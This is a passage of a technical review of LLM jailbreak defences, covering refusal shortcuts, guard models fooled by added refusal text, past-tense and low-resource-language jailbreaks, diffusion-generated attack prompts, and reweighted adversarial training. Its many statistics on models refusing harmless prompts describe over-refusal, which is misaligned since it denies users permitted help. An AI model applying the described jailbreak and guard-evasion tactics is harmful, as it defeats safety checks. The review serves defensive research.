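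Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone aren't enough to identify which features are shortcuts, so better clustering can't solve every problem. Their example has one label and two yes-or-no features. In a safety version, the label is whether to refuse, feature 1 is whether the prompt mentions a weapon, and feature 2 is whether it uses role-play. The data come from two equally large sources, but nobody recorded which prompt came from which.

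| | Feature 1 matches the label | Feature 2 matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, source 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Case A, source 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Case B, source 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Case B, source 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Pooled data in either case | 75% | 85% |

In case A, role-play is the shortcut because its link to the label changes between sources. In case B, the shortcut is the mention of a weapon. The pooled data are identical in both cases, so a method that has only the pooled data can't identify which feature is the shortcut.

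Methods that infer groups therefore depend on assumptions. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager and colleagues, 2020) infers groups from a reference model, which works best if that model relies entirely on the shortcut. Lin and colleagues tested this method on coloured digits. Its test accuracy was 67.2% when shape was the reliable feature and colour the shortcut, but 17.8% when the roles were swapped. A related method that used the true groups scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

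A developer can find clusters with a high loss, but deciding what the model should ignore takes outside knowledge. Lin and colleagues suggest using extra information such as when or where someone collected each example. For prompts, the source dataset and date are easily obtained labels of this kind.

### When a disguise appears only on harmful prompts

Jiang and colleagues built WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers. They designed it around four groups, like those in Waterbirds: plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts. They made the disguised prompts by combining two to seven of the tactics they had collected. They then trained Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus different parts of the dataset.

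| Safety data added | ASR, disguised harmful prompts | Disguised harmless prompts refused | ASR, plain harmful prompts | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 59.1% | 8.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 8.8% |
| Plain prompts only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Disguised prompts only | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 6.8% |
| Disguised harmful prompts only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 32.1% | 7.2% |

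The model trained only on disguised harmful prompts refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts, yet still answered a third of the plainly worded harmful requests. It had apparently learned to respond more to the disguise than to the harm. Adding disguised harmless prompts to the training data cut refusals of such prompts to 2.8%. The disguised test prompts came from the same process as the training data, so the effect on real users' prompts may differ.

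Group DRO can't fix this shortcut if the data contain no disguised harmless prompts, because an empty group has no loss. It might even make the problem worse. If every group is a form of harmful prompt, the worst group will be the form the model refuses least, and giving it more weight teaches the model to refuse that form.

Adding unrelated harmless data doesn't necessarily help. When Xue and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with generic harmless instructions, it refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 1% when they trained it with harmless prompts built from the harmful ones.

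### Grouping by intent

Wu, Tong and colleagues put the same seven disguises on harmful and harmless requests and treat all versions of a request as one group. In their method, WIFA, each target answer restates the undisguised request and then gives the model's original response to it, so the model learns to identify the request before deciding whether to help.

They developed two training methods from these data. WIFA-Boost trains on the full set, then trains again on the harmful examples and the plain harmless requests. A-GCRT uses a score $s$ that measures how strongly the model leans towards starting a refusal rather than an answer. For three versions of a harmful request with an average score of $\bar s$, it adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

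$$0.3\Big( \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} (s_i-\bar s)^2 + \max(0,\, 5-\bar s) \Big)$$

Scores of 8, 5 and −1 average 4 and give a penalty of 4.5, because the model would refuse two versions and answer the third. Three scores of 4 have the same average but give a penalty of only 0.3. For a harmless request, the last term becomes $\max(0,\, 5+\bar s)$, which pushes the model towards answering.

A-GCRT penalises disagreement within a group, while group DRO compares the average losses of different groups. A-GCRT is therefore not a form of group DRO, which the paper only cites. Its results show how well intent groups work with a consistency loss, and nobody appears to have run group DRO on intent groups.

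The table shows what each part contributed on Qwen2.5 7B. The disguised harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test with five kinds of rewording. The harmless prompts, which sound harmful, come from OR-Bench.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful prompts only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| + plain harmless prompts | 40.8% | 72.7% |
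| + disguised harmless prompts instead | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| Restated requests, plain harmless prompts | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Restated requests, disguised harmless prompts (WIFA) | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% |
| A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% |

Disguising the harmless prompts helped much more when the answers also restated the request. Disguising alone didn't reduce over-refusal, unlike in the WildJailbreak experiment. However, OR-Bench doesn't use the training disguises, so it doesn't directly test for that shortcut. The order of training also matters, since reversing WIFA-Boost's two stages left refusal of disguised harmful requests at 22.2%, about where it started.

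A-GCRT needs both penalty terms. The model refused 74.5% of the harmless prompts with only the agreement term and 48.7% with only the other term. The refusal rate is also sensitive to the target of 5 in the formula. It was 29.3% with a target of 2.5 and 49.4% with 7.5. Wu, Tong and colleagues had fixed the target before trying these alternatives, but another model might need a different one.

Both methods were also tested on Llama and Mistral models. The attack figures below are averages over the three models, and the two adaptive attacks were tuned separately for each model.

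| Test | Original models | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, 15 unseen attack families | 47.2% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| ASR, adaptive GCG | 47.1% | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| ASR, adaptive random search | 49.6% | 12.7% | 21.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, Qwen | 25.7% | 56.0% | 17.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused, Llama | 30.9% | 64.3% | 38.9% |
| Harmless prompts refused, Mistral | 16.1% | 36.9% | 28.5% |

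Five of the 15 "unseen" families are human-written persona prompts, which resemble two of the training disguises. Without those five, the average attack success rate still falls from 39.5% to 9.5% with WIFA-Boost and 11.9% with A-GCRT, so the gain doesn't depend on that resemblance. WIFA-Boost resists adaptive attacks better but roughly doubles over-refusal on all three models. A-GCRT lowers over-refusal only on Qwen.

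Averages hide weak groups here too. After WIFA-Boost, Mistral refused 44% of the disguised requests in SORRY-Bench on average, but it refused 97% of those in a simple cipher and only 1.6% of those that used a logical argument. On Qwen, enciphered requests account for about 70% of A-GCRT's average gain, and the size of that gain depends on which model judges the replies. One judge model counted 10% of the original model's replies to enciphered requests as refusals, while GPT-4o counted 98%. With GPT-4o as the judge, A-GCRT's average gain is 11 points instead of 25.

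### The same shortcut in guard models

Developers often add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the training data for several of these classifiers. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, 10,651 replies to harmful prompts contained a refusal, and all were labeled harmless. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat any reply with refusal wording as safe, even if harmful content follows.

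To test this, they took harmful replies and added a short refusal, leaving the rest unchanged. At least one of three refusals flipped the verdict of WildGuard, a guard trained on that dataset, from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the harmful replies. Three neutral sentences did so on only 0.7%. On a second test set, refusals at the end of the reply flipped the verdict on 59.4%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies were much less affected. Their rates on the first test were about 5%, close to those for neutral sentences.

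Feng and colleagues cite group DRO only for the idea of a misleading association, and do not train or test it. Their fix switches off up to 8.6% of the guard's internal components without retraining. Across seven guards, this cut the average flip rate from 16.4% to 3.4% and left ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged.

Group DRO couldn't have corrected WildGuardMix, because its group of harmful replies with a refusal is empty. In the other dataset examined, 114 harmful replies contain a refusal and 20,491 don't. With equal group weights, each of the 114 would count about 180 times as much as a reply in the larger group, which would magnify the effect of any wrong labels among them.

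## What gets past models trained against an attacker?

Training against an attacker mainly protects a model from the kinds of attack that attacker searches for. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or translating it into a less widely used language, could get past models that resisted much more elaborate attacks. One explanation is that the attackers used in training start from too few prompts. A method published in February 2026 is meant to fix this by generating more.

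### Past-tense and translated requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested past-tense versions of 100 harmful requests on eight models, with 20 attempts per request. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one answer harmful. GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for past-tense ones, and a single attempt was enough for 57% of requests. Suffixes optimised in an attack on another model worked on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o.

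R2D2 had the highest rate of the eight, at 98%, up from 23% for direct requests. Its training against optimised suffixes had apparently done little to protect it from requests written in a different tense. With a stricter judge model, the rate rose from 21% to 56%, so the failure appears under both judges but its size is uncertain.

Training on refusals of past-tense requests stopped the attack but increased over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on different requests. When the refusals made up 2% of the mix, ASR fell from 74% to 24% and over-refusal rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, ASR was zero but over-refusal was 22%, and at 30%, over-refusal reached 61%. Adding harmless past-tense questions to the mix might have limited over-refusal, as disguised harmless prompts did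 in the WildJailbreak experiment.

The newest past-tense results are for image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that an adaptive version succeeded on 67% to 100% of requests across three generators, although a table in the same paper gives an average of about 62%. There seems to be no comparable recent test on text chatbots.

Researchers have followed up more on translation. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, cites a 2024 finding by Deng and colleagues that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages, which have little training text.

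Translating a harmful request into a low-resource language may no longer be enough to jailbreak a model. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) covers four such languages and somewhat older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Translating a single request no longer worked well, but automated multi-turn conversations drew harmful answers 59.5% of the time, and human red-teamers reached 77%. Replacing machine translation with human translators raised the success rate by about 30% in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so some of the apparent safety in those languages had come from bad translations.

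### Two sources of error

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu and colleagues treat the past-tense and translation failures as symptoms of a general weakness in adversarial training. Ideally, a developer would minimise the loss under attack over all the prompts that might lead to harm:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

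Here $q$ is the real distribution of prompts $x$ and harmful answers $y$, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the prompt. In practice the developer has a fixed list of prompts and an attacker that may miss the worst change to each one. Let $\hat R$ be the loss that training measures, and $R_{\text{emp}}$ the loss it would measure on the same list with a perfect attacker. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

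$$R_{\text{pop}} - \hat R \;=\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - \hat R)}_{\text{search error}}$$

Suppose the attacker finds an average loss of 0.2 around the training prompts, where a perfect attacker would find 0.5, and the average loss over all real prompts is 2.0. The search error is 0.3 and the coverage error is 1.5. Running the attacker for more steps could remove at most 0.3 of the total shortfall of 1.8, because the attacker would still start from the same prompts.

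Hu and colleagues connect this split to two kinds of jailbreak. A model-specific prompt, such as an optimised suffix, exploits one model's quirks and seldom works on others. A data-specific prompt is ordinary language that tends to be followed by a harmful answer in the text most models learn from, so it often works on many of them. They argue that adversarial training handles model-specific prompts well but misses data-specific ones that are very different from the prompts used in training.

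### Distributional Adversarial Training

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to write new prompts and then runs CAT on them. It starts from 100 harmful behaviours in the HarmBench training set, each paired with the opening of a compliant answer. The diffusion model, LLaDA, writes 1,000 prompts that could plausibly lead to each answer. A judge model, StrongREJECT, scores the target model's replies for harm, and the developer keeps the 16 highest-scoring prompts per behaviour, 1,600 in all.

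The generated prompts reduce the coverage error and CAT's embedding attack reduces the search error. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\, y,\, y_{\text{refusal}})\Big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where $D_{\text{harm}}$ is the list of harmful answers, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty on harmless prompts. The embedding attack adapts to the model throughout training, but the 1,600 prompts stay the same.

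### What the theorem requires

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the coverage error that remains when generated prompts stand in for real ones. They assume that the loss under attack always lies between $-M$ and $M$. They also assume that, averaged over harmful answers, the total variation distance between the real prompts for an answer and the generated ones is at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

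where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average loss under attack on generated prompts. The proof is short. If two distributions are a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ apart, the average of any quantity between $-M$ and $M$ differs between them by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Applying this to each harmful answer and averaging gives the result.

With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average loss on real prompts is at most 1 higher than on generated ones. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is 10, the full range of the loss, so it is uninformative. The bound is therefore useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, as the fidelity assumption requires. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for open-ended text, because that would require knowing how likely every possible prompt is.

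The method also departs from the theorem. Hu and colleagues note that a developer could guarantee a bounded loss by clipping it, but they trained without CAT's loss thresholds, so $M$ could be very large.

The filtering step departs further from the theorem. Keeping only the top 1.6% of a distribution gives a new distribution at a total variation distance of 0.984 from the original. Even if the generator matched real prompts perfectly, the filtered prompts would be almost as far from them as possible, and the bound would be close to useless. The theorem therefore doesn't justify filtering, though filtering may still be sensible because it concentrates training on prompts that work.

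Even a small $\varepsilon$ wouldn't rule out jailbreaks. Suppose the generator never produces one kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the real distribution, but otherwise matches that distribution. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and with $M = 5$ the average loss can be off by at most 0.1. But an attacker who knows about the missing kind of prompt can use only prompts of that kind.

### Both parts are necessary

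Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, which was not the source of the training behaviours. The table shows ASR for five attacks on Llama 3 8B. "Random edits" are about 1,000 slightly scrambled copies of a request, "repeated asking" sends the plain request 1,000 times, and "diffusion prompts" are 1,024 prompts from a diffusion language model. The last column is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered, so a lower figure means more over-refusal.

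| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Repeated asking | Diffusion prompts | Best-of-all ASR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT (perturbation only) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
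| Varied prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT (varied prompts and perturbation) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT, which trains with perturbation alone, resists random edits completely, but diffusion prompts get past it. Training on varied prompts alone protects well against diffusion prompts but hardly at all against random edits. Both models have a best-of-all attack success rate (ASR) of 88%. Combining the two methods lowers this to 36%, with the same over-refusal as CAT.

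In the row for varied prompts, training on a fixed set of generated prompts, without an attacker in the training loop, roughly halved the success rates of GCG and PAIR and caused less over-refusal than the methods that perturb vectors. It still required some red teaming, because choosing the prompts meant generating 100,000 candidates and trying them on the target model.

On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT's best-of-all attack success rate was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. The DAT-trained model answered 46.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 54.4% for the CAT-trained model and 74.8% for the original model. The comparison with CAT isn't quite fair, since the embedding attack took 40 steps in DAT's training and 20 in CAT's.

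DAT's advantage over earlier methods also depends on refusing more harmless prompts. When Hu and colleagues tuned it to answer almost as many harmless prompts as the original Llama 3, it was only about as robust to diffusion prompts as earlier methods, which failed on at least 77% of requests in the main test. A developer who can't accept more over-refusal would gain much less robustness than the table suggests.

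### How much depends on one attack?

DAT's advantage over the other defences comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts. The table implies that without that attack, the best-of-all ASR would be 8% to 18% for DAT, 4% to 10% for MixAT and 13% to 17% for CAT, so MixAT would look at least as good as DAT. The lower limits assume that the remaining attacks succeed on the same requests, and the upper limits that they succeed on different ones.

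The attack and the defence are closely related. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack, and DAT uses the same technique to write its training prompts. Three of DAT's five authors also worked on the attack, and both papers use LLaDA models as generators. Training on one sample of a generator's prompts and testing on another is close to the best case for any defence. The improvement against GCG and PAIR shows that varied prompts teach the model something beyond one generator's style, but those gains are much smaller.

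Lüdke and colleagues reported that the attack had success rates of 88% against MixAT and 98% against latent adversarial training on Llama 3. It used 2,000 prompts per request, written without access to the target model. With 100 prompts per request, it also succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting.

A stronger generator might get past DAT too. Lüdke and colleagues compared three generators and found that those trained on more text succeeded more often against the hardest targets. The best one was trained on about nine times as much text as the generator that wrote DAT's prompts. Testing DAT against prompts from a better, unrelated generator would be far more informative than the existing test.

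DAT's results also vary between experiments. In the main table, diffusion prompts have an ASR of 32% on Llama 3. In a separate experiment on the number of training prompts, the same attack had an ASR of 54% after training with one prompt per behaviour and 22% after training with 16, the number used in the main test. Hu and colleagues don't explain why 22% is lower than the main result, but it probably reflects more refusals, since the models in this experiment answered only about 40% of the XSTest prompts.

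The judge, StrongREJECT, adds further uncertainty because it both selected DAT's training prompts and scored the test answers. It rates harm from 0 to 1, and Hu and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that had passed the same threshold. By their counts, people rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper matches its percentages to the wrong counts.) Attacks with many attempts are especially prone to this error, since the judge could wrongly score any of the attempts as a success.

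*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the threshold matters. On 40 requests, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the success rate of diffusion prompts from 78% to 23% against latent adversarial training, and from 75% to 23% against a CAT model. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues also found a bug in the original attack code, which its developers have since fixed. DAT's results came out four months before this paper and may predate the fix.

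These defences are still unsafe under stricter scoring. Limbach and colleagues also trained the diffusion generator on feedback from each target. At the 0.8 threshold, this adaptive attack succeeded on 45% of requests to the latent-trained model and 53% of those to the CAT model, and at 0.5 it succeeded on every request to both. They didn't test DAT, so its resistance to this adaptive attack is unknown.

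DAT also hasn't been tested on the failures that motivated it. Hu and colleagues open their paper with past-tense and translated requests but include neither in their tests. LLaDA may have written some past-tense prompts among the 1,600. A fairly inexpensive experiment could show whether it wrote enough of them, or any in less common languages.

### Why this is not reweighting

DAT changes which prompts are in the training data and weights them equally. Reweighting the original HarmBench requests couldn't do the same, because it can't add new prompts. In DRO terms, DAT moves the centre of the ambiguity set. The embedding attack can still reach only nearby inputs, but it now starts from 1,600 varied prompts instead of 100 plain requests.

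However, the filtering step resembles hard-example upweighting, because it gives a weight of one to the 16 generated prompts that best elicit harm and zero to the other 984. Hu and colleagues compared training on these 16 with training on the 16 least effective of the same 1,000, after adjusting for over-refusal. Diffusion prompts then succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the most effective prompts and 61% after training on the least effective. Training on just one effective prompt per behaviour resulted in a success rate of 54%, which is still lower than the 61% from training on 16 ineffective ones.

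Choosing examples by difficulty can therefore make a large difference when the pool is varied enough. The effect is much larger than the one Gupta and colleagues found when they compared hard jailbreak prompts with random ones. Part of the gap between the two results comes from the baseline, because the worst 16 prompts are a weaker comparison than a random 16 would be. Many of the worst prompts may have had little to do with the harmful request.

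## What happens when reweighting is added to adversarial training?

DAT gives the attacker better starting prompts but weights all its examples equally. A developer can instead leave the attacker unchanged and reweight its examples. This tests the most modest claim for reweighting, that it can improve on equal weights when the attacker is the same.

### Weighting whole types of attack

Combining reweighting with adversarial training began with image classifiers, where training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers against several attacks at once. Each attack produced an altered version of every training image. One strategy was to train on all the versions equally, and the other was to train only on the version of each image with the highest loss.

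Training on the worst version is close to group DRO in which each attacker's examples form a group. The developer doesn't have to label the groups because each example's source is known. But group DRO targets the attack with the highest average loss, whereas Tramèr and Boneh chose the worst attack separately for each image. The table shows the difference for two harmful requests.

| | Loss under attack A | Loss under attack B | Worse of the two |
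|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Request 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Equal weighting minimises the average of all four losses (1.05). Group DRO minimises the loss under the stronger attack (1.2), and a stricter version minimises the loss when the worst attack is chosen for each request (1.8). Group DRO therefore targets the success rate of the strongest single attack, and the stricter version targets the best-of-all ASR.

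Tramèr and Boneh tested two attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One attack changes every pixel slightly, and the other can concentrate its changes on fewer pixels. They counted an image as correct only if the model withstood both. Training against one attack gave 16.4% or 53.1% accuracy, depending on the attack. Training against both gave 59.4% with equal weights and 61.1% with only the worst version of each image. Most of the gain came from including both attacks, and the weighting added less than two points. Both models trained against the two attacks had reached 100% training accuracy, so there may have been little loss left to reweight.

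An attacker can also combine the listed attacks. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation with weaker pixel changes, the accuracy of a model trained on the worse of the two attacks fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Reweighting the two groups cannot produce images with both changes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, made the weighting adjustable. For $K$ attacks with losses $\ell_i$, their method picks the weights that maximise

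$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \ell_i - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The second term is a charge for moving away from equal weights. If two attacks have losses of 1.2 and 0.4, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at $\gamma = 20$, and 0.7 and 0.3 at $\gamma = 2$. At $\gamma = 0.8$ or below, the stronger attack gets all the weight.

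They tested a small network on handwritten digits, again counting the stronger of two attacks on each image. Accuracy was 72.2% with equal weights and 73.4% with learned weights. They then added a term that encourages the attacks to change an image in different directions, which raised accuracy to 74.1% with equal weights and 74.3% with learned ones. On a second network, adding the term shrank the difference between equal and learned weights from 0.5 points to almost nothing. Making the attacks more varied improved accuracy more than learning the weights did, and learning the weights helped little once the attacks were more varied.

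### Choosing the worst jailbreak

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) applies worst-attack selection to language models. Its method, RPO, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and searches for 20 tokens of defensive text that the developer adds after each user's message. Every 50 steps, the program tries three types of jailbreak on each of 25 harmful requests and keeps the one that makes a harmful answer most likely. It then adjusts the defensive text to make a refusal more likely.

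RPO still involves red teaming, because it generates new GCG and PAIR attacks against the current defensive text. The third attack type, a set of human-written jailbreaks, stays fixed.

On Vicuna, the defence cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 16% and GCG's from 58% to zero. Human-written jailbreaks were also one of the three attack types used in training, but their success rate fell only from 79% to 70%. This may be because Zhou and colleagues optimised the text on Llama 2, where those jailbreaks never worked. The program would then seldom have picked them as the worst attack, so its weighting could miss weaknesses in other models such as Vicuna.

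The gains also depended on which harmful requests were tested. RPO cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6% on one benchmark, but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench, which covers a wider range of harmful behaviour. Across six attacks on HarmBench, four of which were not used in RPO's training, the average success rate on GPT-4 fell from 19.2% to 15.7%.

*MixAT* later tested the released defensive text on Llama 3. The text roughly halved PAIR's success rate, but GCG's rose from 47.5% to 60% and that of human-written jailbreaks rose from 82.5% to 100%. The best-of-all ASR rose from 90% for the undefended model to 100%. The main experiments in Zhou and colleagues' paper don't compare picking the worst jailbreak with picking one at random, so they don't show how much the selection contributed.

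### WARDEN changes only the weights

The closest thing to a controlled test came in May 2026. Zhang and colleagues took three existing methods, CAT, CAPO and MixAT, and kept each one's attack, training data and training budget. Their addition, called WARDEN, replaces the average of the losses in each training batch with the KL-DRO objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\epsilon + (\lambda+\kappa) \log\Big( \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)} \Big) \Big\}$$

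Here $B$ is the number of attacked prompts in the batch, $\epsilon$ limits the KL divergence from equal weights, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The sum $\lambda+\kappa$ corresponds to $\tau$ in the earlier KL formula, so a smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on the hardest prompts.

Suppose a batch has four attacked prompts with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5. If $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.1, the best $\lambda$ is about 1.3, and the hardest prompt's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.45. If $\lambda$ were 5, its weight would be only 0.30. Because a prompt is hard only relative to the others in its batch, and WARDEN uses no groups, the method is hard-example upweighting and not group DRO.

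Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ in two main ways. The optimised variant solves for the best value in every batch. The learned variant starts at 5 and adjusts $\lambda$ gradually during training. Both add little computation, since $\lambda$ is a single number.

The table gives the average ASR over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The harmless requests are the 40 simple requests Xhonneux and colleagues wrote. Zhang and colleagues retrained the CAT and CAPO baselines but used released models for MixAT.

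| Model and base method | ASR: equal weights | ASR: learned λ | ASR: optimised λ | Harmless requests answered (equal / learned / optimised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 97.5% / 95% / 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100% / 95% / 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 97.5% / 55% / 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 90% / 100% / 97.5% |
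| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.25% | 0% | – | 97.5% / 100% / – |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.25% | 0.1% | 85% / 97.5% / 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5% / 97.5% / 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% / 65% / 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.25% | – | 90% / 100% / – |

Reweighting lowered the average ASR in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and in the other two it was already zero. That consistency is the best evidence that reweighting helps, although the size of the gain varies greatly.

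Reweighting produced its largest improvement in Mistral, which had the weakest baseline. CAPO alone had reduced the share of plainly worded harmful requests that Mistral answered only from 80% to 67.5%. With optimised reweighting, the share was 32.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute gains like this to the many high-loss examples that the base method leaves behind. A longer run or a stronger attack might also have improved such a weak baseline, but they don't report trying either.

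The choice of base method also mattered more than reweighting on Mistral. CAT with equal weights had an average ASR of 10.0%, about half that of CAPO with the best reweighting.

### The cost in refusals

On Zephyr, the optimised variant lowered CAPO's average attack success rate by about ten points, but the model answered only 19 of the 40 harmless requests, down from 39. CAPO trains on no harmless prompts, so nothing in its data directly counters a stronger push towards refusal. On Llama 3, the learned variant of CAT reduced successful attacks in the test to zero, but the model answered only 26 of the 40 harmless requests, down from all 40. This happened even though CAT trains on harmless prompts.

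Reweighting had no consistent effect on the share of harmless requests answered, which fell in seven of the 16 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in three. The most favourable result was for CAPO on Mistral with optimised reweighting, which answered one fewer harmless request out of 40 while its ASR halved.

However, these harmless requests are too simple to reveal much over-refusal. In *MixAT*'s tests, a Llama 3 model trained with that method answered 85% of them but only 40% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues didn't use XSTest, so they may have missed an increase in over-refusal caused by WARDEN.

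### How strong should the reweighting be?

When Zhang and colleagues raised the reweighting limit $\epsilon$ for CAPO on Mistral, the average ASR fell until $\epsilon$ was about 0.1, then rose again. They think it rose because stronger reweighting concentrates training on too few examples. The best limit also depended on the model and base method, with chosen values ranging from 0.05 to 0.8.

The method of setting $\lambda$ made an even larger difference. In this comparison, the average ASR was 20.6% with an optimised $\lambda$, 36.9% with a learned one and 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5. The fixed version did worse than CAPO without reweighting, which had an ASR of 44.1%.

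Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't adapt to each batch, while the optimised $\lambda$ quickly falls to levels that give sharper weights. That could explain why the optimised version does best, but not why the fixed one does worse than equal weights. If a $\lambda$ of 5 keeps the weights too even, the result should be close to the 44.1% for equal weights. Either the losses were large enough for a $\lambda$ of 5 to produce very uneven weights, or results vary a lot between training runs.

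The Llama 3 results also complicate the case against a fixed $\lambda$. The learned variant of CAT adjusted $\lambda$ with a learning rate of 0.00001, so $\lambda$ could hardly have moved from its starting value of 5 over the 760 training steps that *MixAT* lists for CAT. With $\lambda$ nearly fixed, this variant had the lowest ASR and the most refusals of any CAT model on Llama 3.

### Is the effect larger than the noise?

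On Llama 3, the optimised variant lowered the retrained CAT model's average ASR from 6.25% to 4.5%. The released CAT model for Llama 3, also trained without reweighting, scored 1.25% in the same test. The 5-point difference between the two models trained without reweighting is nearly three times the gain from optimised reweighting. Part of it reflects a trade-off with helpfulness, because the released model answered only 85% of the harmless requests while the retrained one answered all of them. Still, the difference shows that ordinary variation in training can affect ASR more than reweighting does.

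The test also leaves little room for improvement on this model. Llama 3 without adversarial training had an average ASR of 5.0%, lower than the retrained CAT model's and only half a percentage point above the optimised variant's. In *MixAT*'s tests, undefended Llama 3 averaged about 44% over the same four kinds of attack, so the two teams' tests must differ in some important way.

Each test used only 40 harmful requests, so the confidence limits are wide and a handful of answers accounts for the smaller gains. The optimised variant's gain on Llama 3 comes from two fewer successful GCG attacks and one fewer harmful answer to a plainly worded request, slightly offset by a rise in the success rate of human-written jailbreaks. MixAT's improvement on Zephyr, from 1.25% to zero, comes from one fewer harmful answer to a plainly worded request and an equally small drop for human-written jailbreaks.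 The halving of CAPO's ASR on Mistral is harder to attribute to chance, since all four attacks became less successful.

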